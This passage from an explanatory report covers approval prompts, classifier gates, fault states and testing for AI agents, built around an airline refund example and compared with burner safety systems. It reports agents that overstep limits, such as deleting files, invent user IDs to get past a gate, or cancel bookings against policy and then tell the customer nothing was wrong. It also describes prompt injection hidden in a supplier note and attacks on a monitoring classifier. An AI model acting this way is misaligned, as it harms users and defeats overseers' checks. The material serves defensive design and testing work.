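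The model counts only time and assumes that the agent can redo any step, so the airline can't safely rely on it alone. If each of the seven steps in the cancellation task has a 2% error rate and c, d and r are equal, the model places a single check at the end, after the refund has gone out. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions include factors other than time and mandatory checks for high-stakes actions. The airline should therefore first put checks before its commit points, then use the model only to space out any others.

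### Did the schedule save time?

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule with 48 people from a university community, who supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played the cooking game Overcooked. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's checks and once with a single check at the end. The researchers took the errors from real agent failures and placed them early, midway or late in the task. Each participant also had one run without an error.

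Tasks took 229 seconds on average with the model's schedule of intermediate checks and 265 seconds with a single check at the end, a saving of 13.5%. The schedule saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came midway, but made the task 4.5% slower when the error came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks and seven preferred the single check.

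The agent in this study had success rates of 87.5% to 93% per step, so it would finish a task of 8 to 16 steps without an error only about a third of the time. Six of each participant's seven runs contained an error. Checks would save less time with a more reliable agent. The participants also never tried a simple alternative, such as a check every four steps, so the study shows that checking midway can help but not that people need this model to choose when to check.

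### What many prompts do to reviewers

Both the model and the approval prompts in most products rely on a person who checks carefully every time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. The high approval rate does not prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless, and users probably reject some plans because they want a different approach, not because they see a danger. Still, the difference suggests that people think harder about a plan than about one more command in a long series.

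An experiment commissioned by Anthropic gives more direct evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do programming work with Claude Code, and replaced the text of one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The testers knew they were in a study, though not what it measured, and the files were not their own. They may have been less careful than developers whose own files were at risk, but that does not easily explain why refusals were less common later in a session.

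Developers describe the same tendency in themselves. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Participants could choose several answers:

| How they handle permission requests | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check the named file | 31.8% |
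| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

One interviewee said that approving everything defeats the purpose of a fast agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". But about three quarters of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. These figures are self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues recruited participants through professional contacts and social media, so the real share of careful readers is probably lower.

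The study also warns against inferring permissions from past approvals. Someone who has approved the same request 20 times may trust it, or may be tired or rushing to meet a deadline. If the airline's software stopped asking after a supervisor quickly approved 20 small refunds, it could be relying on approvals the supervisor gave without checking.

### What 290 reports of damaged files show

Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Most (205) were issues users filed on GitHub, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user explicitly requested the destructive action. They developed their categories from 100 reports, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its labels by hand.

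User review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking or approved its actions wholesale. In 31, including six of those 80, the prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run, so even a user who reads the whole prompt does not know what will happen.

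The reports are much better evidence of how approval fails than of how often it fails, so these numbers are not incident rates. Only 158 of the 290 reports describe confirmed harm, while 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 point out a weakness that had not visibly hurt anyone. People are also more likely to report a wiped drive than a small loss, and they do not report sessions in which nothing went wrong. Automatic approval appears in 80 reports, or 28%, but we cannot tell from this share how dangerous it is without knowing the number of sessions. Anthropic says that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. If that share were typical of all 13 products in the reports, automatic approval would appear in about a quarter of the reports even if it had no effect on risk.

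### When a permitted action completes a forbidden workflow

A better approval prompt has to show more than the next action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. The agent follows hidden instructions in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send that file to the auditor. The agent may use the e-mail tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks harmless. To recognise the problem, the reviewer has to know that the file came from the raw invoice rows and that the user wanted only the totals sent.

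The airline has the same problem with a repeated refund, because the second request looks just like the first. A useful prompt would show that this payment brings total refunds to $600 on a $300 ticket.

Hossain and colleagues designed an interface that makes such connections. It shows the user's restriction verbatim, the exact pending action, and one or two sentences describing what the action would do given the earlier steps. In the invoice case, the reviewer reads that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor. The interface does not show a verdict on whether this breaks the rule, and it links to the events behind the description so the reviewer can check them.

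The study compared four interfaces, with 20 volunteers for each. All 80 volunteers decided on six legitimate and six unsafe requests, for 960 decisions in total.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
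| The arguments, the restriction and a log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts rather than from organising them. The last two interfaces contain the same information, so the difference between them measures the effect of organising it. After adjustment for task type and length, the new interface reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The gain in comprehension is also uncertain. The time saving, about five seconds per decision, is a little more certain.

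The interface did not help with violations that depended on a chain of steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such unsafe requests with either version. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one short statement is too compressed for these cases. Fuller prompts also seem to make people more reluctant to approve legitimate requests, although the differences are small.

Even with the best interface and accurate statements, participants in the study approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They had only 12 requests to decide on, and half were unsafe. A supervisor who sees one bad refund a month would probably pay less attention. Real software would also sometimes get the statements wrong. In a separate test, the monitor that generates them detected 107 of 120 violations, and a reviewer who learns to trust the summary may well approve the other 13.

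The monitor did well as a gate with no person involved. With a small Llama model as the agent, it reduced the number of attacked runs with an unauthorised effect from 52 to 6 out of 120. The agent completed 100 legitimate runs, down from 104 without the monitor. Hossain and colleagues conclude that software should decide the cases it can, and that people are most useful when the record is incomplete.

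### Rules that users write themselves

A company could let users write their own rules in advance to reduce the number of prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan compared this with approving each action and with automated review. According to Salerno and colleagues, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions, and those who wrote rules stopped fewer overreaching actions. In an analysis of the first 94 participants, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did.

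Salerno and colleagues point out that people who wrote rules mostly chose "ask me", so they still had to make decisions at prompts. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw there, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action. The two groups saw different mixes of prompts, so writing rules may not have caused the difference. But the result gives little support to the idea that users who have set up a policy will be more alert when prompted.

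### Replacing prompts with a classifier

Anthropic's solution is to have a model review the agent's actions. In August 2026, it made this "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the software handles each tool call:

1. It allows calls that only read, and edits inside the project folder, without further review.
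2. For most other calls, a model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the model reconsiders the call with step-by-step reasoning and makes the final decision.
4. If it refuses, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to take over.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. The agent's explanations therefore cannot influence its decisions, and hostile text on a web page does not reach it directly. However, the classifier also lacks facts that appear only in tool results. In the airline task, it would not receive the fare or the record of which flights had been flown, so it could not replace a gate that reads the booking record.

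Anthropic published these error rates:

| Test | Error | Quick answer only | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Blocked a harmless call | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Allowed the action | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Allowed the attempt | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second step prevents many needless refusals but increases the number of dangerous actions that get through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

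In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that people had mostly approved. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had let through, while the testers stopped six that the classifier had let through. Together they would have caught 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. This is a strong case against asking a tired person to approve every command, but weaker evidence about a careful reviewer who gets a few well-prepared requests. Anthropic calls auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

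The rest of Anthropic's evidence is weaker. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have been doing different kinds of work, and a model graded the harm. In an outside test of instructions hidden in web pages and other content, none of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, fewer than one attack in a thousand succeeded against the latest Claude models without permission checks, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed attacks against the classifier, which still missed 7% of them after improvements. Anthropic, which sells the product, reported all these figures.

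Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, object that a model guarding another model may fall for the same manipulation. They also argue that even a perfect judge would sometimes lack information that only the user can supply, because whether an action matches what the user wants can depend on things the user never wrote down. The misses Anthropic describes support this point, since the classifier mostly failed at judging consent.

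Wang, Li and Tian also argue from industry practice. In April 2026, they counted 15 of 21 agent products that asked for approval during a run and none that used a model to check actions against the user's intent. Auto mode does make that check and is now a default, which greatly weakens this argument. They also concede that approval as it works today turns users into "OK-button machines", so the human alternative in their comparison is not reliable either.

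A classifier that replaces approval prompts also makes errors, but fatigue does not make it less accurate after 50 prompts, which matters a lot for routine commands. However, a flaw in the classifier affects every user at once, and an attacker can practise against it. For the airline, the classifier is most useful for checking free text, such as whether an e-mail promises something the customer is not owed. The gate can compare the refund with the fare. The supervisor then handles only the few questions that neither can settle, such as whether the insurance covers a family emergency, and has enough time to read the claim before answering.

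## How checkpoints and fault states are tested

The airline has to test its gate by proposing calls that break the rules. A few successful refunds are little evidence that the gate works, because an agent that follows the rules never proposes a call the gate should block. The airline also has to make components fail on purpose to test the fault states.

### Five tests of the refund

The tester sends the calls from a script, because a model might never attempt them, and uses test accounts instead of real customers' accounts. To find out what happened, the tester checks the booking system, the payment provider and the mail server, and does not count the agent's own report as evidence.

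| Test | What the tester does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped step | Proposes the refund while reservation R is still active | The gate refuses and names the missing cancellation; the provider receives nothing |
| Parallel calls | Proposes the refund and the confirmation e-mail in one turn, then rejects the refund a minute later | The refund waits and the gate refuses the e-mail; neither goes out, even after the rejection |
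| Stale approval | Approves the cancellation, then marks the first flight as flown before the call runs; repeats the test with a harmless note on the booking instead | The gate refuses the first cancellation and allows the second |
| Crash after payment | Kills the harness when the provider has accepted the $300 but the harness has not stored the reply | After the restart, the fault state begins, a lookup finds the payment, and the task resumes at the notice; the provider lists one refund |
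| Unavailable gate | Shuts down the gate and proposes the refund | No money moves; the agent can still transfer the customer to an employee |

The test needs the harmless note because a gate that refused every old approval would still pass the first half. The skipped-step test also needs a valid case, in which the agent cancels first and the refund goes through.

### Does the gate refuse what it must?

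Five tests cannot cover every order in which requests, approvals and cancellations might arrive. SoundGate's core is small enough to check more thoroughly. Khan wrote a mathematical model of the records the gate keeps and how each operation changes them.

He first used a model checker, a program that starts with empty records, applies every possible operation, and does the same from each new state until it finds no more. In every state it tests certain rules, for example that no effect is both released and rejected. With two runs of two effects each, it found 729 states. The number is easy to reconstruct:

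1. While a run is open, each of its two effects can be new, held, released or rejected, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 combinations.
2. Cancelling a run drops its held effects, which leaves 3 × 3 = 9.
3. Closing a finished run deletes its details, so only two states remain, depending on whether somebody had cancelled it.
4. Each run therefore has 27 states, and two runs have 27 × 27 = 729.

The largest check, with four runs of three effects, covered 74,805,201 states in about 29 minutes. No state broke a rule.

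A model checker can examine only a limited number of runs, but a proof by induction has no such limit. When the gate starts, its records are empty, so no effect is both released and rejected. Khan proved for each operation that if the rules hold before it, they hold afterwards, so they hold after any number of operations on any number of runs. A proof checker accepted all 68 parts of the argument. He also used another tool, Verus, to prove the gate's main guarantees for a model that follows the program line by line.

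These methods examine the model, but the airline would run a program written in Rust. Khan compared the two with differential conformance tests, which send the same operations to both and check after each one that the answers and records agree. He found no differences in 12 million random operations, or when he tried all 20 possible operations from each of the 729 states.

Khan calculated from the random tests, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a disagreement is below one in four million per operation. This applies only to operations chosen the way his test chose them. Because operations in the same sequence are not independent, the limit can instead be calculated from the 200,000 sequences tested. That gives about one in 67,000 per sequence, which is still low.

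Randomised tests and model checking found two errors that ordinary tests had missed, and Khan fixed both. In the first, an agent could submit a refund for approval and then submit it again marked as not needing approval. The gate released the refund but left the old request open, so a supervisor who approved that request would have released the refund a second time. In the second, a rejection that arrived after an effect had been released marked the effect as rejected as well as released.

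He also put five deliberate errors into the program to check whether his tests could detect a faulty gate. The comparison with the model caught four. The fifth matters only when a decision and a cancellation arrive together. A tool that tries every possible timing of two competing threads caught it.

### What the verification leaves out

Khan tried to check the program itself exhaustively, but the tool got stuck in Rust's standard data structures, so he did not prove that the program always behaves like the model. The proofs also don't cover the compiler, the standard library, the operating system or the disk. He tested the connection to the gate separately with about 180,000 malformed messages, and none made the gate release anything.

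The bigger gap for the airline is that the proofs cover the gate but not the rest of the airline's software. They take each effect's key and approval flag as given. If a developer forgets to flag the refund, SoundGate releases it without approval, and every theorem about the gate still holds. The wrapper that waits for the gate's decision before paying is also ordinary code outside the proofs, so the airline has to run its five tests on the complete system.

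### Testing for stale approvals

SoundGate does not check whether the facts behind an approval have changed. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested guards that do check this. They used 16 operations on a PostgreSQL database, such as deleting a file or granting somebody access. After an agent read a record and before it acted, they introduced a change that either made the action unsafe or did not matter.

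| What the guard does | Unsafe actions allowed | Actions blocked after a harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses if anything in the system has changed | 0% | 100% |
| Refuses if the record's version number has changed | 0% | 80% |
| Checks again the facts that make the action safe | 0% | 0% |

Without a guard, 45.5% of all decisions led to an unsafe action. A separate check just before the action did no better, because the test made the change only after the check had run. The airline's system should therefore check whether any flights have been flown in the same database operation that cancels the booking.

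The third guard works only if its list of facts is complete. It failed to stop any of the five added hazards that its conditions did not cover. A version check also needs a reliable version number. When the guard used the number the model had written in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe action, compared with none when the software had recorded the number. One small model, Phi-4-mini, miscopied the number in 43.7% of its proposals.

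Zheng, Long and colleagues timed the changes to cause trouble, so these figures are useful for comparing guards but not for estimating how often approvals go stale in practice.

### Does legitimate work still finish?

Blocking a forbidden action can help an agent complete its task. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied the airline tasks of *τ²-Bench*, where the booking tools do not enforce the policy. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of observed failures left the wrong data in the database without any tool reporting an error. For example, an agent could cancel a reservation against the rules and tell the customer that nothing was wrong.

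Each of the four added gates is a short program that reads the database before the agent changes it. One checks whether the customer may cancel, one checks baggage charges, and one stops changes to the number of passengers. The fourth requires the agent to read a record before changing it. Each agent attempted all 50 tasks several times.

| Agent | Attempts per condition | Success without gates | Success with gates |
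|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, repeated | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The gates also made GPT-4o mini more consistent. Its chance of completing a task in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked an action, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a forbidden cancellation. The tested agents with gates solved it in 16 of 16 attempts, while those without gates solved it in at most 1 of 16, because the gate checked the booking itself instead of relying on the customer's claims.

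The result for GPT-5.2 is less certain, since Reddy and colleagues did not repeat the test and the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points. They also used the same 50 tasks to write the gates and to measure the gains. The repeat with GPT-4o mini used new random seeds but no new tasks, so it doesn't show how the gates would handle unfamiliar requests.

All 161 refusals by the cancellation gate were correct, but 40 of the 42 by the baggage gate blocked a change that the task required. Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with almost all of the gain, but their test of removing one gate at a time only partly supports this. Removing the cancellation gate from a set of five lowered success by just 2 points, although removing any of the others raised it.

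In several cases, the gates did not help:

- In one airline task, a gate refused the agent repeatedly, and the agent failed all five attempts because it never found a permitted solution.
- With GPT-5.2, three tasks in which gates refused calls went worse than without gates.
- On eight retail tasks, success went from 40 to 37 of 64 attempts. The retail tools already enforce many of the rules, and a mistake in a gate blocked retries that the tool would have accepted.
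- On BFCL, a benchmark of function calls, the gate never refused anything in 200 tasks, because bad calls there usually produce an error anyway.

Reddy and colleagues also let a call through if the gate crashes, so that a bug cannot block legitimate work. This is reasonable in a benchmark, but it would fail the airline's fifth test.

The review by Dantas and colleagues describes another study with a much worse result. A gate on *τ-bench* stopped up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Blocked agents invented user IDs to get past the identity check, and the gate refused them again. The study used two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, and nobody has replicated its figures. Weak agents may fail most of these tasks even without a gate, so the low score alone does not show how much harm the gate did. The result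 is still a reason for the airline to count completed tasks as well as refusals.

The review's main figure for runtime monitoring also comes from a single study. ProbGuard, a monitor that uses earlier runs to estimate how likely a violation is, reduced household agents' unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the agents still completed 80.4% of their tasks. None of the 38 studies in the review compared this approach with strict blocking on the same tasks. Dantas and colleagues give their lowest certainty rating to the findings on both ProbGuard and the *τ-bench* gate.

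They found little evidence on how much time checking adds. Of six systems that check agents during a run, only AgentSpec came with a delay figure in milliseconds, and none of the studies measured how much longer a whole task takes. Checking plans in advance has so far worked for plans of 5 to 30 actions, which would cover the seven-step cancellation but not a programming task with hundreds of steps. For SoundGate, Khan measured a typical delay of 7 to 11 milliseconds per effect when the gate saves its record to disk, which hardly matters for a refund.

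### How refusals change later behaviour

The airline can also test a gate with few resources by replaying old traces. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses this method to compare monitors on identical behaviour, without the randomness of a live model. Its central finding is that a monitor's value depends as much on what the trace records as on what the rule language can express. For example, if the airline's logs contain only tool names, it can't detect a refund for the wrong reservation by replaying them.

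A replayed agent cannot react to a refusal, so Ray also ran live tests. A small Qwen model with 7 billion parameters worked through AgentDojo tasks while reading text that contained an attacker's instructions. Another model judged each proposed call, and the gate dropped calls with high risk scores. Ray ran 949 episodes in each condition:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
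|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, higher threshold | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |

The smaller judge prevented most attacks by blocking most calls. In the office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet this judge reduced the share of tasks completed from 26.4% to 16.3%.

Ray then repeated the 389 episodes from the three groups of tasks in which attacks had sometimes worked, and compared each episode with and without the gate. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and five only with it. With the larger judge, 29 succeeded only without the gate and 22 only with it, so the outcome differed in 51 episodes but the total number of successful attacks fell by seven.

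Ray concludes that blocking one call can lead the agent to take different steps, during which another attack succeeds. This is plausible, but some of the changes may be due to chance. Without any gate, the same 389 episodes produced 45 successful attacks in the first test and 38 in the second. To separate the two causes, a tester would have to run the ungated episodes twice and count how many outcomes differ between the two runs.

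The airline should do this with its own agent. After the gate blocks a refund, the tester should let the agent continue and record whether it explains the decision, transfers the customer or tries to offer a voucher.

### Does every effect pass through the gate?

A gate can pass all these tests while another route to the payment provider remains open. Some such routes are visible in the design. Dantas and colleagues describe AgentProof, a program that reads an agent's workflow as a graph and checks its paths before the workflow runs. It checks graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second. Of 18 workflows, 55% failed a rule about where a human has to approve. AgentProof cannot check calls that a model makes up during the run.

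The airline also has to test the installed system, because a restriction in the design may be missing from a particular server. Khan built a harmless tool without the SoundGate wrapper and had it try to cause effects through files, a local connection and shared memory. All three attempts succeeded on an unrestricted system and failed with the restrictions on, while effects submitted to the gate still worked.

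One of his tests first attempts a write that the restriction should block, to confirm that the operating system is enforcing it. If the write succeeds, the test stops. Without this step, a tester could mistake a restriction that was never switched on for one that works.

The airline can keep checking after launch by comparing the provider's list of refunds with the gate's list of releases. Any refund without a matching release has bypassed the gate. This check detects a bypass only after the money has gone, but it also finds routes around the gate that nobody thought to test.

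### Does the fault state hold when components fail?

Fault injection means deliberately crashing or disconnecting a component to see how the rest of the system reacts. Khan killed SoundGate in the middle of a run and restarted it. After the restart, the gate still blocked effects it had already released and effects from cancelled runs, and it accepted new work. When he didn't start the gate, the wrapper blocked the effect.

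These results depend on SoundGate writing each release to disk before it answers the request. A crash can leave the last entry half written, and the gate can safely ignore that entry because it had not yet answered the request. If an earlier entry is damaged, the gate will not start until somebody repairs the log. It does not save requests that are still waiting for approval, so the agent has to submit them again after a crash.

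A company can run three copies of the gate to keep it working when a machine fails. When Khan killed the leading copy, another took over within 1.9 seconds and still blocked a second release of the same effect. He did this once and calls it a demonstration, not a full study of failures. His proofs also don't cover the software that keeps the copies in agreement.

Khan killed the gate, but the airline's fourth test kills the harness during a payment. The tester should do this at several points:

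1. Before the gate releases the refund, the harness should submit it again after the restart.
2. Between the release and the payment request, the provider should have no record of the refund, and the harness should send it with the original identifier.
3. After the provider has accepted the refund, the harness should find it through a lookup and not pay again.
4. After the harness has stored the result, the task should continue with the notice.

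In every case, the provider should end up with one refund of $300. A second refund would mean the harness lost the identifier or ignored the fault state. If there is no refund, the harness probably treated the release as proof of payment.

The tester should also check that the permitted actions work during a fault and that a second crash does not clear the fault. The airline should repeat these tests whenever it changes a tool or updates its framework, much as industrial plants regularly proof-test their safety equipment.

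## How agent checkpoints differ from step sequencing in physical plants

Like the airline's agent, an automatic gas burner carries out a short task with a dangerous step in the middle. If gas flows before there is a flame, it can fill the furnace and explode. Engineers prevent this by fixing the order of steps and adding checks that can't be skipped. Much of this approach carries over to agents, but some of it relies on springs and valves, which a booking system lacks.

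### How a gas burner starts

Details vary between models, but a typical start has six steps:

1. The control checks its sensors before it turns anything on. According to Trane's *Low NOx Sequence of Operation*, the ignition control of one heating unit confirms that the gas valve is off and that the air-pressure switch is open, as it should be while the fan is still.
2. The fan blows leftover gas out of the furnace, which engineers call the purge. Beckett's *7590D Sequence of Operation* describes a 30-second purge whose timer starts only when a switch detects moving air. Having turned on the fan is not enough.
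3. The burner moves to its low-fire position, the setting for a small flame. A US Army manual, *TM 5-3895-374-24-2*, describes a control that waits up to ten minutes for a switch to confirm this and locks out if it does not. A control that has locked out will not start again by itself.
4. The control turns on the pilot, a small flame that lights the main burner. If the Army's control detects no flame within ten seconds, it shuts the pilot off and locks out.
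5. If it does detect a flame, it opens the main gas valve and gives the main flame a short time to light.
6. The burner runs. If the flame goes out, the control closes the gas valves and locks out until a person resets it by hand.

Trane's unit tries to light three times before it locks out, while the Army's control tries once. Both limit how long each attempt lasts, and so how much unburned gas can collect.

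### Sequential function charts, interlocks and trips

Larger plants run such sequences on a programmable logic controller, an industrial computer that reads sensors and switches equipment. Engineers often write the program as a sequential function chart, which Lundteigen (2026), in *Hardware and Software Logic*, describes as a graphical language in which each function is a step and conditions govern the transitions between steps. The burner's pilot step would turn on the igniter and the pilot gas, and the program would leave that step only when a flame was detected. The airline's stage table has the same structure.

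In these charts, some actions stop when their step ends, while others continue until a later step turns them off. The igniter should stop with its step, and the fan should keep running. If a programmer sets the pilot gas to continue and forgets to turn it off, it keeps flowing after its step ends, much as a permission that nobody revokes stays in force after its stage ends. A chart can also have parallel branches, and it fixes the order of steps only within each branch, so it does not prevent an action on one branch from taking effect before an approval on another.

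A start condition, such as the low-fire switch in step 3, has to hold when a step begins. Other interlocks apply for as long as the equipment runs and cause a trip, or automatic shutdown, when their condition fails. In *UFC 3-430-11*, a set of US military design criteria for boilers, interlocks cut off the fuel if the flame goes out or the water in the boiler runs low.

An agent's checkpoint relies almost entirely on the conditions checked before a step starts, because an action such as a refund takes effect the moment it is committed and can't be shut off afterward. In a physical plant, a burner's gas may flow for hours, and closing the valve at any point prevents further harm.

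### Hold, stop and abort

Plants that make products in batches need several ways to interrupt a sequence. ISA-88.00.01, from the automation standards body ISA (2010), sets out models and terms for batch control, including the states of equipment and procedures. E Tech Group's *Understanding S88 States* lists the usual states. A procedure can rest in a state such as held or end as complete, stopped or aborted, and it passes between these through transient states such as holding and aborting.

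PackML adapts these states to packaging machines. The OPC Foundation's *6.3.8 PackMLExecuteStateMachineType* defines its pauses, *6.3.7 PackMLMachineStateMachineType* its controlled stop, and *6.3.6 PackMLBaseStateMachineType* its abort. The airline could use the same distinctions:

| State | Packaging machine | Airline agent |
|---|---|---|
| Held | Pauses for a reason inside the machine, such as low material; may run empty | Waits for a supervisor's approval; may still look things up |
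| Suspended | Pauses for an outside reason, such as a blockage further down the line; usually resumes without an operator | Waits because the booking system is down before the cancellation; resumes when it is back |
| Stopped | Has come to a controlled stop | Completes any refund it owes, then starts no new task |
| Aborted | Has made a rapid safe stop after a fault; leaves only on an explicit command, after somebody has corrected the fault | Has a refund with an unknown outcome |

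The transient states would help with a problem Khan found in agent frameworks, where a harness reports a run as cancelled while a leftover thread is still sending a refund. A packaging machine is "holding" until it has completed every step needed to pause, and only then is it "held". A harness could likewise report "cancelling" until every tool has finished or can no longer act.

An abort can come at almost any moment. PLCopen's *Mapping of OMAC State Diagram* translates the machine states into a sequential function chart and adds abort exits throughout. The airline's harness also needs a way into a fault state from every stage, including those where nobody expects trouble.

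Restarting is much easier for a physical machine than for an agent. After an abort, someone clears the fault and the machine returns to the beginning of its cycle. A burner also starts over, and its purge removes any gas left from the failed attempt. An agent has no equivalent of the purge, so the harness has to determine how far the task got and continue from there.

### A separate safety system

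The controller that operates a plant can fail, so plants with serious hazards also have a safety instrumented system. This system has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches, and it shuts the plant down if a measurement goes beyond a safe limit. Carrone, in *Controls and Machine Protection Systems*, says the international standard IEC 61508 recommends this separation but allows safety functions inside the ordinary controller under certain rules.

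The *VHA Boiler and Associated Plant Safety Device Testing Manual* (Burch, Dyer and Maples, 2024) sets stricter requirements for boilers at US veterans' hospitals. A signal used for process control may not also feed a safety system, and the safety control must be in an enclosure with no other controls. Instrumentation Tools' *Burner Management System Logic and Interlock* summarises similar rules that require independent logic, hardware, inputs and outputs for large burners.

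Sharing a sensor between a controller and its safety cutoff is dangerous. Suppose a boiler's water sensor sticks at "full". The controller stops adding water, and because the cutoff uses the same sensor, it doesn't shut off the fuel when the boiler runs dry. A separate sensor for the cutoff would still detect the falling water.

The shutdown circuit that Lundteigen describes also protects against its own failures. Current flows only while a pressure switch and a level switch are both closed, and the plant runs only while current flows. The plant shuts down if a measurement passes its limit, the wiring breaks or the power fails. The circuit also has a bypass, which keeps the plant running whether or not the two switches are closed. Bypasses are useful during tests, but the protection is lost if someone forgets to turn one off. Burch and colleagues therefore allow a bypass switch only on the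 low-water cutoff, and it has to spring back when the tester releases it.

### Working out a failure probability

Engineers rate a safety function by its safety integrity level, or SIL. For functions that rarely have to act, the level depends on the average probability that the function fails when needed. Carrone gives these bands:

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
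| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

A shutdown valve can stick open without anyone noticing, because it is supposed to be open while the burner runs. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure. Suppose the rate of such failures, λ, is one per million hours, and the time between proof tests, which look for hidden failures, is τ = 8,760 hours, or one year.

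1. At time t after a test, the probability that the valve has already stuck is 1 − e^(−λt). This is close to λt when λt is small.
2. The probability therefore rises almost in a straight line, from zero just after a test to λτ = 0.00876 just before the next.
3. The average over the year is half of the final value: λτ/2 = 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2 = 0.00438.

This is about 0.0044, which is in the SIL 2 band. If the burner needs the valve once a year, the valve will fail to close about once in 228 years. Monthly tests would reduce the average to about 0.00037, in the SIL 3 band. To earn a SIL rating, the valve must also meet the standard's requirements for how engineers design, test and document a safety function.

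### Why the calculation does not fit an agent's gate

The airline might want to calculate the same figure for its refund gate. The calculation rests on several assumptions, and most of them fail:

- The failure rate is constant. This is reasonable for a valve in its normal working life, but software does not wear out. If a developer writes the flown-flight rule incorrectly, the gate is wrong from the first day and remains wrong until somebody corrects it. Carrone calls faults of this kind systematic and says that probabilistic methods are not valid for them. The formula could still describe some hardware failures, such as a disk that silently loses the record of past refunds.
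- A proof test finds every hidden failure, and the repair makes the valve as good as new. For a burner, this is roughly true. The Army manual has a technician shut off the pilot gas and start the burner, which must lock out without trying to open the main valve. The Government of Manitoba's *Initial Start Up Procedure for Input Exceeding 400000 BTU* includes a test in which the gas valve must close when the inspector removes a simulated flame. A test of the gate finds only mistakes in the kinds of request the tester thought of, and repeating it every year on unchanged software adds little.
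- Demands are rare. The table applies to functions needed at most once a year, but a busy gate may face ten bad refunds a day. If it failed halfway between yearly tests and nobody noticed, about 1,800 bad refunds would go through before the next test. IEC 61508 rates functions in continuous use by dangerous failures per hour instead. On that scale, one failure per million hours is only SIL 1.
- Demands do not seek out failures. A flame does not wait for the valve to stick before it goes out. An attacker who finds a request that the gate mishandles can send it again and again.
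- Two protections do not fail together. The calculation for a single valve does not need this, but it matters as soon as the airline adds a second gate as a backup.

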